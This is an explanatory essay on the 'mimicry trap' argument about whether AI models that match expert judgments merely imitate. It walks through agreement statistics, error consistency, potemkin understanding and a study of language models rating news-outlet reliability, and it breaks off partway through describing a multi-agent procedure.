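# The Mimicry Trap in AI Evaluation: When Matching Expert Judgments Is Dismissed as Statistical Imitation

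## What the mimicry trap is

The mimicry trap is a way of arguing about artificial intelligence in which a critic grants that a system has performed well, calls the performance imitation, and leaves no possible result that could count against that conclusion. These arguments usually start from a result like the one in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025). Loru, Nudo and colleagues had six AI models rate news websites as reliable or unreliable, found that the ratings often matched those of professional raters, and concluded that statistical approximation was taking the place of human judgment. One of the team, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, put it more bluntly in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (2026): "Where a human judges, a model correlates."

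That reply may well be right. It is an example of the mimicry objection, the claim that a system matches experts without judging anything. Some versions of the objection can be tested and others can't. In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro (2026) set out to name the untestable kind. People can easily confuse the two kinds, because "trap" sounds like a criticism of everyone who has called a model an imitator.

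### How a language model learns

The systems in dispute are mostly language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, has about 70 billion of them. To train a model, software first cuts an enormous collection of text into tokens, short pieces that are often only part of a word. The network takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that did come next. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller,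 and repeats the process over trillions of tokens.

The penalty depends on how closely the network's probabilities match what people wrote, not on whether what they wrote was true or supported by evidence. If someone wrote that a website "is known for publishing conspiracy theories", the network lowers its penalty by giving "conspiracy" a high probability after "publishing", whether or not the writer was right about the website. "Statistical imitation" is therefore a fair description of this stage of training.

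Some researchers think the description covers the finished system too. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes language models as "stochastic pattern-completion systems", which move from one piece of language to the next by probability and form no beliefs about the world. Quattrociocchi's Scientific American essay compares them to a doctor who has never encountered a body, and has only read millions of patient reports and learned how a diagnosis typically sounds. Most people who found this out about their doctor would want another one, even if the doctor had been right so far.

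The description fits less well after the first stage, when developers move on to what they call post-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training techniques, such as refining a model for particular tasks. Some post-training is still imitation, since the model learns from example answers that people have written. But some of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and the training program rewards the ones that score well, whether or not they resemble anything a person has written. An answer might score well, for instance, because another program has confirmed that its arithmetic is correct.

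Developers also explicitly aim for judgment. In *Claude's Constitution*, a document Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgment to strict rules because judgment can adapt to new situations and "weigh competing considerations". This is evidence of what Anthropic wants, but Askell and Carlsmith warn that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the document. They also expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts because human text played such a part in its training.

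The claim that language models only imitate is therefore ambiguous, because "language model" can refer to different systems. Gilestro counts at least five: the base model produced by the first stage of training, the chat model, the agent that can use tools, the combination of people and a model working together, and the commercial product built from several of these. His strongest claims are about agents, human–AI combinations and products. He claims very little for base models, which are also the systems that the description "imitation" fits best.

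### The definition

As Gilestro defines it, the mimicry trap needs three elements together:

1. a prior commitment, often based on what an entity is made of, that it cannot have a certain ability;
2. behaviour from that entity which would count as evidence of the ability if another entity produced it;
3. a way of interpreting the behaviour (as imitation, simulation, surface pattern-matching, or answers met in training) that keeps the commitment safe.

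Suppose a newspaper editor is sure that software cannot judge whether a source is credible. A program then rates a thousand unfamiliar websites much as a professional would. That record would get a human trainee hired, but the editor replies that the program has merely reproduced what such ratings look like.

The editor hasn't done anything wrong yet. Gilestro says explicitly that each element can be legitimate on its own. Everyone starts with some opinion about what a given system can do, and it is reasonable to doubt that a pocket calculator can judge poetry. Knowing how a system was built is also a fair basis for such an opinion. Gilestro asks readers to imagine the same language model recovered from an alien probe, with identical behaviour and internal workings but no known history. He suspects many people would think it more likely to be intelligent than the model they know. He still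 accepts that construction history is real evidence, and that a sceptic who uses it is not being obviously inconsistent. Reinterpreting a good performance can be legitimate too, as when a teacher learns that a student saw the exam paper the night before.

The trap exists only when the reinterpretation would work on any evidence. Suppose the editor says, "Try it on websites founded after its training ended, with the names removed. If it still does well, I'll change my mind." The editor is not in the trap, because this mimicry objection comes with a test. The editor is in the trap if they would dismiss a good result as "better imitation" and give the same answer to every other conceivable result. Their apparent hypothesis about the program has then become, in Gilestro's phrase, "a stipulation in empirical clothing". Gilestro offers seven diagnostic tests for spotting this change.

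Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, multiplies the starting probability by a factor that depends on the evidence. Strong enough evidence can therefore convince a stubborn doubter who gives the program one chance in a thousand of being able to judge. It can't move someone who starts at zero, because zero times anything is zero. Few critics would say outright that they start at zero, but those in the mimicry trap end up in the same position by treating each new result as exactly what an imitator would have produced anyway.

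Being in the trap is a fault in how a person argues, and the person's conclusion may still be true. Suppose a parrot recites the answers to an algebra test. An onlooker who insists that no bird could do algebra, whatever it did, is in the trap but is right that this parrot can't do algebra. Showing that a critic is in the trap therefore leaves open whether the machine can judge. The critic's denial is no evidence either way, so someone still has to examine the machine.

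The definition is also hard to apply in practice, because it depends on how a critic would respond to evidence that is mostly not yet available, and readers usually have only the critic's published text. A critic who names no test in that text might name one if asked.

### Four things a critic may be denying

"It isn't really judging" can mean several different things, and evidence that answers one of them may leave the others untouched.

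The simplest claim is that the system does not get the right answer consistently, or does so only on familiar cases. Anyone who believes this expects it to make mistakes and can count them.

A critic may instead accept the system's record but deny that it exercises judgment, which means weighing reasons against a standard. For a news website, the standard might include correcting errors and disclosing who owns the outlet. A person who judges by that standard finds the relevant facts, decides how much each one matters, and changes the verdict if the facts change. A system could be reliable without doing any of this. If it had memorised a list of disreputable websites, for example, it would keep calling a site unreliable after the site had reformed. Loru and colleagues make roughly this objection, accepting much of the models' agreement with professional raters but disputing how the models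 reached it.

Understanding is harder to define. It means something like grasping what words refer to and what follows from them, and philosophers disagree about whether that requires senses, a body or a life among other speakers. Quattrociocchi goes this far in his essay, writing that a language model cannot distinguish truth from plausibility because "it cannot represent truth in the first place", and that it cannot form beliefs or check them against the world. This is a much bigger claim than the one about news websites. An experiment on how models rate websites could make it more or less plausible but could hardly establish it, and here he relies on a general view of what language models are.

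Whether a language model is conscious, meaning that it has experiences, is a separate question. A reader can be certain that no language model has ever felt anything and still want to know whether one weighs evidence about a website. Gilestro also sets consciousness aside, remarking that people can attribute intelligence to a corporation without supposing it is conscious. Askell and Carlsmith leave open whether Claude has some kind of consciousness, but they still write at length about the judgment they want from it.

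Gilestro writes about intelligence, which is not one of the four. By intelligence he means the ability to reach goals in many different settings, especially unfamiliar ones, by adapting one's behaviour to them. This is broader than judging well in one field but less demanding than understanding, and he agrees that a sceptic may reasonably accept intelligence in his sense while denying understanding. If someone denies that a system that behaves intelligently is intelligent, he asks them to specify which further property is missing, why that property belongs to intelligence rather than to consciousness or something else, and what evidence would bear on it. The same request makes sense when a critic denies that a system has judgment, though the critic's answer could be better or worse than it would be for intelligence. A critic with no account of intelligence may still have a good account of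 what it takes to rate a newspaper.

### The paper and its five claims

*The Mimicry Trap* is a philosophy preprint by Gilestro, whose laboratory at Imperial College London studies insect cognition. The paper grew out of a talk he gave in Amsterdam in November 2025. He posted the first version online on 4 February 2026 and a revised one on 11 May.

Gilestro revised the argument substantially between February and May, accusing fewer people and making it harder to dismiss. In February he described the trap more loosely, as a framework that defines genuine intelligence so that certain entities can never qualify. He also wrote that an argument with several of his warning signs was probably a rationalisation and not a good-faith inquiry, and he treated the worry that a model had seen the test answers in training as unfalsifiable by design. In May he gave the three-part definition, called checks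 for leaked answers a routine part of good evaluation, and objected only to people who raise the worry whatever the checks find. He also added a list of stronger sceptical positions, several of which he regards as open questions. One of these is grounding, or whether a model's words connect to perception and action at all.

In it he sets out five claims, each more contestable than the one before:

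1. Some arguments that deny intelligence to AI are unfalsifiable, because the people who make them cannot say in advance what evidence would change their verdict.
2. The same structure turns up in otherwise unrelated disputes, about animals and about people whom others held in contempt.
3. Several influential arguments about language models have this structure, among them the argument that a system which predicts the next token cannot really reason.
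4. The evidence from behaviour and from inside the models is incompatible with crude mimicry accounts, though it does not settle harder questions about understanding or agency.
5. Blanket denial that language models are intelligent therefore needs a positive argument of its own, and can no longer stand as the default.

A single genuine example would establish that some denials are unfalsifiable. The historical claim needs more support, and the history fits the definition less neatly. Gilestro's main case is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston whose poems local printers refused to publish in 1772 because they did not believe an African woman could have written them. Eighteen prominent Bostonians examined her and signed a statement that she had. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had produced a Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". Gilestro sees this as a pure example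 of the trap, because Jefferson accepted the poems but denied that she was a poet. (He stresses that he is comparing the shape of an error, not the wrongs done to enslaved people with anything at stake over software.) Yet Jefferson also called the poems "below the dignity of criticism", which sounds like a low opinion of the poems themselves. And the printers' doubt, though bigoted, was about authorship, which an examination could test.

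The animal cases raise a similar difficulty. Gilestro describes bumblebees that learned, by watching a demonstrator, to roll a ball to a target for sugar, and that later rolled the nearest ball instead of the one they had seen moved. Sceptics, he reports, kept replying to such findings that insects act on reflex. He recounts much the same resistance over tool use in crows, where critics responded to each demonstration by asking for something more. But he adds that scientists now broadly accept that crows reason about causes. If decades of evidence changed the critics' minds, then at least some of them were slow and unfair but still persuadable, though for a long time an observer could not have distinguished them from critics whom no evidence would persuade.

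The claim about present-day arguments depends on what particular critics have written, and a critic could escape it by pointing to a test they had already named. The claim about evidence concerns the machines themselves, so if it turned out to be wrong, the unfalsifiable arguments would still be unfalsifiable. Gilestro considers both claims well supported but more open to challenge than the claims about unfalsifiability and history, and he thinks a reader who accepts only the latter two has already accepted much of what the paper offers. He expects the most resistance to the claim about the shift in the burden of proof, so he qualifies it: people may stay undecided about grounded meaning, for example, for as long as they like, provided they can say what would help them decide.

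## What agreement with experts can and cannot show

Suppose a language model and a professional rater each sort the same 100 news outlets into reliable and unreliable, and agree on 86 of them. Two people who rated the outlets without looking at them could agree almost as often, if both called nearly every outlet reliable.

### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement, here 86%, takes no account of luck. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, does:

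kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of outlets on which the two raters would be expected to agree if each kept their own proportion of "reliable" verdicts but assigned them independently of the other. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree on every outlet and 0 when their agreement equals chance agreement.

If each rater calls 50 outlets reliable, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.86 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.72. If each calls 90 reliable, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa drops to (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22.

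| | Each calls 50 reliable | Each calls 90 reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Both say reliable | 43 | 83 |
| Both say unreliable | 43 | 3 |
| They differ | 14 | 14 |
| Percentage agreement | 86% | 86% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| F1 for "unreliable" | 0.86 | 0.30 |

The last row gives F1, another common measure, which treats the expert's verdicts as correct and is calculated separately for each category. For "unreliable", precision is the share of outlets the model called unreliable that the expert also called unreliable. Recall is the share of outlets the expert called unreliable that the model also called unreliable. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. In the right-hand column, the model and the expert each name ten unreliable outlets but agree on only three, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.30. The F1 for "reliable" in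 the same column is 0.92, so it matters which category a reported F1 is for.

Real figures can be just as far apart. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), two people labelled 179 examples of how models' reasoning fails and agreed on 83.5% of them, a kappa of 0.659. A language model labelled the same examples, and its kappa with each person was below 0.1. On one labelling task in *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), an automatic classifier and a model acting as judge had a kappa of 0.00.

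Some studies report instead whether a model ranks things in the same order as experts do, which is much easier to achieve. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from research on conversational systems in which two scoring methods ranked the systems identically, while their agreement on individual answers ranged from 0.12 to 0.61. Errors on single cases can cancel out in an average. A matching ranking is good enough for choosing between two chatbots, but it is less helpful to the owner of a news website that the model has misjudged.

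### How well experts agree with each other

A kappa of 0.6 would be poor for reading a thermometer but might be impressive for grading poems, because people agree less about poems. Researchers therefore compare a model's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with one another on the same cases. Many recent figures come from studies of models as judges, in which a language model grades work that people would otherwise grade.

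In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, experts compared pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. In *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark from Google DeepMind, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna graded work on 50 tasks and agreed with experts on 96.2% of verdicts (kappa 0.91). The experts in that study agreed with each other 99.8% of the time, so the model disagreed with an expert about nineteen times as often as another expert did. In *GDPval*, the grader disagreed with experts 34% of the time and the experts disagreed with each other 29% of the time, so that grader came closer to being interchangeable with an expert, despite its lower agreement rate.

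The tasks also differed in how much judgment they left to the grader. Singh and colleagues gave their grader a long checklist for each task that stated the expected value or property for every item. The professionals who wrote the checklist had already decided what mattered, so agreement on it is good evidence that the model can inspect a spreadsheet but rather weak evidence that it can weigh reasons against a standard.

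Researchers can also turn the comparison into a formal test. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the model with each human rater in turn to see which comes closer to the remaining raters, with a small allowance for the model being cheaper. If the model beats at least half of the people, its developers may use it in place of a person. *AltRA-Test* (2026) replaces one member of a human panel with the model and checks that the panel's agreement doesn't fall. About 100 cases are often enough. Both tests address the practical question of whether to keep paying human raters, and they compare only verdicts.

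A model can reach the human level of agreement and still make mistakes that people don't. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026), two researchers labelled why students had made mistakes in 100 excerpts from maths tutoring sessions. They agreed at a kappa of 0.588 before they discussed their differences and settled on a final set of labels. Three language models matched the final labels at between 0.524 and 0.597, so by the usual standard each was about as good as a second person. But the models agreed with each other at between 0.755 and 0.781, because they tended to make the same mistake of deciding that a student had misunderstood a concept when the transcript contained too little to tell. In one excerpt, the recording became unclear partway through a student's division, and all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap where the researchers had declined to diagnose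 anything. Kappa can't reveal this bias because it measures how much raters disagree, but not in which direction.

A high agreement score is also a poor guide to how many decisions would change if a model replaced the experts. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six openly downloadable models against experts on German hospital documents. When the models scored a text on a scale, their chance-corrected agreement often looked respectable beside the experts' own, but replacing the expert panel with one of the best-aligned models changed 57.2% of the ratings. This is possible partly because the agreement measure penalizes near misses lightly. On a five-point scale, a judge who is one point off incurs only a sixteenth of the maximum penalty. When the models had to choose the better of two texts, the replacement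 changed 41.7% of the winners. The models also reversed between 17% and 34% of their choices when the researchers swapped only the order of the two texts, and these reversals are hard to attribute to differences in medical opinion.

Pakull and colleagues also report that on the rating tasks the models diverged most from the experts where the experts were unanimous. Their measure of divergence penalises any departure from a unanimous verdict especially heavily, and the models' errors were on average slightly smaller on those cases, so the finding is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. The audit also covered only one hospital and none of the leading commercial models.

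Expert judgments used as a standard are sometimes unreliable themselves. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), three evaluators with a background in tax law graded the same statements and agreed poorly, at 0.367 on a scale where 1 is perfect. An automated grader's scores still tracked the average of the human scores quite well, with a rank correlation of 0.718. The two figures can't be compared directly because they come from different measures and different numbers of statements. But both results can hold, because individual quirks partly cancel in an average, and a model may follow the average of a profession more closely than most of its members do.

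### A match as evidence

A system could match expert judgments well in at least two ways. It might be competent, meaning that its verdict depends on whatever makes an outlet reliable. Or it might follow a surface cue, a feature that usually goes with the right answer but doesn't make it right, such as a polished website. How strongly a match supports the view that the system is competent depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the match if the system is competent divided by its probability if the system is following a cue.

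In an invented example, an observer starts with a 50% probability that a system is competent rather than a cue-follower, or odds of one to one. A competent system would pass an ordinary test of agreement with probability 0.95, and a cue-follower with probability 0.80, because the cue is usually right for ordinary outlets. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio, so a pass raises the probability of competence only to 54%.

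Now the observer builds a second test out of cases where the cue and the criterion come apart: polished websites that publish fabrications, and ugly ones that correct their errors. These are harder, so a competent system passes with probability 0.80. A cue-follower passes with probability 0.05. The likelihood ratio is 16, and a pass multiplies the odds from 1.19 to 19, which is a probability of 95%. A failure would have reduced the probability of competence to 20%. (If a critic's two hypotheses make every possible result equally probable, the ratio is always 1 and no test can help.)

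So a sceptic can be right to give little weight to a high score on the first test without being in the mimicry trap. It would take seventeen passes in a row on ordinary tests to provide as much evidence as the one ordinary pass and the one difficult pass together, and even that assumes the tests are independent.

Independence here means that a cue-follower that has passed one test is no more likely than other cue-followers to pass the next, and that the same holds among competent systems. Repeated ordinary tests are not independent, because a cue that worked on Monday's outlets will work on Tuesday's. Independence can also fail for the difficult test, because the cue-follower that passed the first test may rely on a subtler cue than polish, one that the observer forgot to remove. If such a system would pass the second test half the time, the ratio for that test falls from 16 to 1.6, and two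 passes bring the probability of competence to only 66%. Most of the work in designing a good test is guessing what the cue might be.

Agreement among several models raises the same problem, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that pairs of them often gave the same answer to questions both got wrong, and more so when both models were accurate overall. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found a similar pattern, and also that models acting as judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. So when three models diagnosed the same conceptual gap from a garbled recording, their agreement was much closer to one independent judgment than to three.

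Real tests rarely produce ratios as clean as 16, but some have a similar design. For *CulturalRiddles* (2026), researchers had people and language models mark answers to riddles from many cultures. On accuracy, the models agreed with the people as closely as the people agreed with each other, with a kappa of about 0.80. The researchers then looked separately at valid answers that differed from the expected one. Individual models rejected 25–29% of these, compared with about 5% of the answers that people had marked simply as correct. Resemblance to the expected answer therefore seems to have influenced the models somewhat, but a judge relying only on resemblance would have rejected nearly all the unexpected answers, and these models accepted most of them.

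### Whether the mistakes match

A system that uses the same method as an expert should find the same cases difficult. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, developed a measure of this called error consistency. They mark two judges' answers as right or wrong, count how often both are right or both are wrong on the same case, and apply the kappa formula to the result. If the judges are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, they would match by chance on p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) of the cases.

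Suppose that two judges each get 90 out of 100 cases right. If their errors were independent, we would expect them to be right or wrong together on 82 cases. If their ten errors fall on the same ten cases, error consistency is 1. If they share only one error, they match on 82 cases and error consistency is 0. An accuracy table would show 90% for each judge either way.

The example also shows that the measure is fragile when judges make few errors. Each additional shared error raises the score by 0.11, so a couple of errors shared by chance can look like a finding. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) examines this problem and ways to report a score's uncertainty. Error consistency also requires a correct answer that doesn't come from either judge. When the experts' verdict is itself the standard, as with professional ratings of news outlets, the experts are right by definition,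 so there are no expert errors to compare.

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to image recognition. One experiment used 1,280 pictures that each combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Pairs of people had an error consistency of 0.331. ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, had only 0.068 with people. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, had 0.066 with people but 0.711 with ResNet-50, so it apparently worked like any other network. Yet on ordinary photographs such networks were about as accurate as people. *LAION-C* (2025) tested newer vision models on a different set of distorted images and found error consistency with people of 0.15 to 0.45, well short of 1.

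Low error consistency is good evidence that two judges work differently, but high consistency is weaker evidence that they work alike. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list by different steps but always produce the same output. Two judges may also get the same cases wrong because those cases are hard, as a blurred photograph would be for almost any method. And a difference in method does not show which method is better. A chess program that loses different games than a grandmaster does may still be choosing its moves for good reasons.

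The evidence on mistakes is mixed for language models. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, compared models with real students on 3,202 multiple-choice questions. When a model chose a wrong answer, it picked the students' most popular wrong answer roughly 50% to 59% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random among the three wrong answers. The probabilities the models gave to wrong answers correlated modestly with the students' choices, at 0.28 to 0.37 with the better of two methods. This may not reflect a shared way of thinking, because question writers make some wrong answers more tempting than others, and a tempting answer might attract any system trained on enough text.

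Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday problems, such as what happens to soup when someone turns on the stove. Both people and models did well when the soup was on the stove and often went wrong when it was on the table. People averaged only 71%. Two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90% and 87%, and their pattern of responses was less like people's. We would expect roughly this result if improvement removes the errors that models share with people, but stronger models may also reach their answers in a less human way.

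### Potemkin understanding

The kind of mistake also matters because exams are designed around the mistakes people make. A teacher can test whether a student understands haiku with a few questions, since people misunderstand haiku in only a few ways. A student who believes the lines have five, eight and five syllables will keep making the same error, so one good question exposes it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) point out that a model might misunderstand haiku in a way no person would and still pass the exam. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages.

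"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a function that labels every possible example valid or invalid. One such function, *f*\*, is correct. A keystone set is a smallest set of questions that a person could answer correctly only if their interpretation is *f*\*. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers a whole keystone set correctly but its interpretation differs from *f*\* somewhere else. The paper concludes that a test built for people is valid for a model only if the model's misunderstandings resemble people's.

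The "only if" is slightly too strong. An exam can still work on a model that misunderstands a concept, such as haiku, in ways no human would, as long as each misunderstanding leads to at least one wrong answer. But examiners choose their questions to catch human errors, so it would take some luck for the same questions to catch all of the model's.

To see how often potemkins occur, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers then asked it to classify, write and edit examples. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme rhymes alternate lines, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then, when asked, answered correctly that it didn't.

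The overall potemkin rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for writing and 0.40 for editing. The writing and editing figures are plain error rates. For classifying, guessing would get half of the questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 stand for guessing. The models misclassified about 28% of the examples. When the researchers also required several correct classifications before crediting a model with the concept, performance on further examples improved only modestly, which counts against the idea that the original requirement was just too easy.

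They also ran an automated version in which a model wrote new questions related to ones it had answered correctly, answered them, and graded its own answers. Its grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time, which they report as 0.62 on the doubled scale. They regard this as a lower bound because a model might also approve its own mistakes. But the figure counts errors of any kind, including arithmetic slips in grading, so it may not be a lower bound on how often the model misunderstands a concept.

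The obvious gap in the study is that nobody gave the same tasks to people. Mancoridis and colleagues write that the models' combinations of right and wrong answers are irreconcilable with anything a human would give, but they support this with examples they judge no competent person would get wrong. A contributor to the forum LessWrong objected in *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* that students often memorise definitions they cannot use. This objection has experimental support. Studdiford and Lupyan note that people who can state the rule for odd and even numbers often mistake 798 for odd, and that many who get it right still consider it less even than 400.

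The same contributor complained that doubling the error rates made them look worse, and halved every column of the results to undo it. Halving was a mistake for writing and editing, where the original 40% was already the true rate. The contributor still thought the results were some evidence that models generalise badly, and guessed that people's error rate would be lower than 20–30%. That guess is plausible for rhyme schemes and less so for game theory. People's actual error rate could have been measured in an afternoon with a few dozen volunteers.

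The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence of how current systems would score. The argument about exams doesn't depend on those rates, though, and newer evidence gives it some support. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) compared which kinds of question are hard for people and for models. People did worst on mathematics and reasoning and best on questions about images, and the order was reversed for 18 models. The two groups answered different sets of questions, so only the order is comparable. People did worst of all on logical deduction, which the models had little difficulty with. Counting objects in a picture was among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for the models. A professional exam has no reason to test this skill, because nearly every human candidate has it.

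## A test case: language models rating news outlets

Loru and colleagues wanted to know how models reach their verdicts and how often experts agree with those verdicts. Their study of news websites introduced the word "epistemia". Team member Walter Quattrociocchi has since cited the study in popular essays as evidence that models only simulate judgment, while Gilestro cites it as an example of the mimicry trap.

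### How well the models matched NewsGuard

The expert verdicts came from NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites by a fixed procedure covering such things as factual accuracy, corrections and disclosure of ownership. Loru and colleagues started with 7,715 English-language outlets. Many sites were dead or blocked automated downloads, and the final sample was the 2,286 outlets that all six models classified. NewsGuard rated 1,188 of these reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

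The models were Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3. Each received the text of one homepage at a time and had to classify the outlet as reliable or unreliable. The prompt contained no examples and no definition of reliability.

The models flagged 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard rated unreliable. They did less well on the outlets it rated reliable, of which GPT-4o mini rejected 32% and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. Across both groups, GPT-4o mini must have agreed with NewsGuard on 76% to 82% of outlets, a kappa of roughly 0.53 to 0.64. That is respectable, but well below what a reader would expect from the 85–97% figure alone.

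Loru and colleagues suggest that the models wrongly rejected so many outlets because a homepage may not show everything NewsGuard looks at, such as how an outlet handles corrections. This seems plausible. A person who saw only the stripped text of a homepage might be suspicious too, but nobody gave people that text, so we can't tell how many of the errors came from the missing information rather than from the models.

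The researchers also compared the models' ratings of 916 of the outlets with those of a second expert service, Media Bias/Fact Check, which has a middle category. The models often agreed with more than 90% of its ratings of high- and low-credibility outlets. For medium-credibility outlets, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick answered "unreliable" 75% and 77% of the time, while Gemini divided them more evenly. Loru and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with models that depend on clear-cut textual cues. But a yes-or-no question has no correct answer for a medium-credibility outlet, and two careful people could easily answer it differently.

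### The political skew and the keywords

To measure how the models' accuracy varied with outlets' political leaning, the researchers repeatedly drew 40 outlets from each combination of leaning and NewsGuard rating and counted the errors. Among outlets that NewsGuard considered reliable, the models rejected right-leaning ones more often than those of the centre or left. Loru and colleagues don't think this shows partisan preference. Extremist rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in the text that models learn from, so a model may treat the vocabulary of the right as a sign of unreliability even in legitimate conservative journalism.

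This skew is the study's best evidence that the models followed a surface cue. They did worse when the cue conflicted with the criterion, as with a reliable conservative newspaper, and a system following the cue would do the same. But the skew doesn't show that they followed only that cue.

The keyword analysis is weaker. For every outlet, each model had to list keywords that justified its rating, words from the homepage that had determined it, and words that summarised the content. For reliable outlets, the models listed terms about transparency and neutrality, along with "local news" and "evidence-based". For unreliable ones, they listed "misinformation", "conspiracy" and "bias", and picked out words such as "trump", "biden" and "deep state" from the homepages. The summaries differed much less between the two groups. Loru and colleagues infer that the models responded more to how outlets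 presented their subjects than to which subjects they covered.

That would be a sensible way to rate news. The researchers nevertheless count the keywords as evidence that the models work by word association. But the task asked for keywords, and anyone who has to justify a verdict in keywords will produce a list of words. A NewsGuard analyst might well write "misinformation" and "conspiracy" too, so the likelihood ratio can't be far from 1. The fact that a few words dominated the lists doesn't strengthen the case either, because a few words dominate nearly all ordinary language, as the researchers point out.

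They also report that right-leaning keywords appeared mostly with unreliable outlets. But they calculated each keyword's leaning from the political labels the models had given to the outlets it described. If a model rates many right-leaning outlets unreliable, the words it uses for unreliable outlets will almost automatically count as right-leaning, so this finding largely reflects the same political skew. The keyword analysis also assumes that a model's stated reasons reveal how it reached its verdict, which is disputed.

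### Rating an outlet by its address

In another test, the models received only an outlet's web address. Gemini's F1 was 0.78, down from 0.86 with the page, and GPT-4o mini's was 0.77, down from 0.79. Calling every outlet reliable would give an F1 of 0.68 for "reliable".

Loru and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that the models evaluate content, though it is not a very strong one. Two similar scores can come from different verdicts, and comparing the verdicts outlet by outlet would show how often the page changed a model's answer. Most newspaper readers could also rate a famous paper from its name, but this doesn't mean they ignore its content when they read it.

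A language model can rate an outlet by its name in two ways. It can recall a rating that an expert service has published, in which case its agreement with the experts is contamination and not evidence about its judgment. Or it can rely on the outlet's reputation, meaning everything people have written about its scoops, lawsuits and retractions. This is a legitimate way to judge a source, and perhaps better than reading the homepage, where an outlet is unlikely to disclose that it regularly publishes falsehoods.

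In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) asked three models to rate the credibility of 47 American and German news outlets by name. The models' ratings had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 with those of Media Bias/Fact Check. GPT-OSS 120B named that service or another source of ratings in 1.8% of its explanations, Llama 3.3 70B did so in 0.04%, and Mixtral 8x7B never did. The researchers conclude that two of the three models had seen expert ratings in training, but say they can't tell whether the high correlations came from memory or evaluation.

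The models' explanations don't settle whether they were repeating memorized ratings. A model can name a rating service without having memorized its rating of a particular outlet, or repeat a memorized rating without naming the source. Mixtral matched the experts about as well as the other two models. The comparison with public opinion is a little more informative. For American outlets, the models' credibility ratings correlated only weakly with those of Democrats (0.36 to 0.44) and not at all, or slightly negatively, with those of Republicans. So if the models were using an outlet's reputation, it was not its reputation with the average American.

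A better experiment would use outlets that were well known when the models were trained but had not yet been rated by any service. Analysts would rate them for the first time, following NewsGuard's procedure. If the models agreed with these new ratings as well as they agree with the old ones for equally famous outlets, this would show that they can match analysts' ratings without having memorised them. A large drop in agreement would suggest that the models had been recalling the old ratings.

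Researchers could test whether a model uses the page at all by showing it one outlet's page under another outlet's name, or by deleting the evidence a careful judge would look for.

| Test | If the model recalls ratings | If it relies on reputation | If it weighs the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous outlet that experts first rated after training | Agreement drops | Agreement holds | Agreement holds if the page is informative |
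| Page shown under another outlet's name | Verdict follows the name | Verdict follows the name | Verdict follows the page |
| Corrections policy and owner's name deleted | No change | No change | Rating falls |

A sensible judge would probably give mixed results on the last two tests, because an outlet's name and its page are both evidence. Loru and colleagues already had most of the pages needed to run those tests.

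### Fifty people and a team of agents

To compare how models and people go about the task, Loru and colleagues built a procedure that both could follow. On the machine side, it consisted of several agents, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash:

1. One agent received six criteria in random order, chose five and ranked them by importance.
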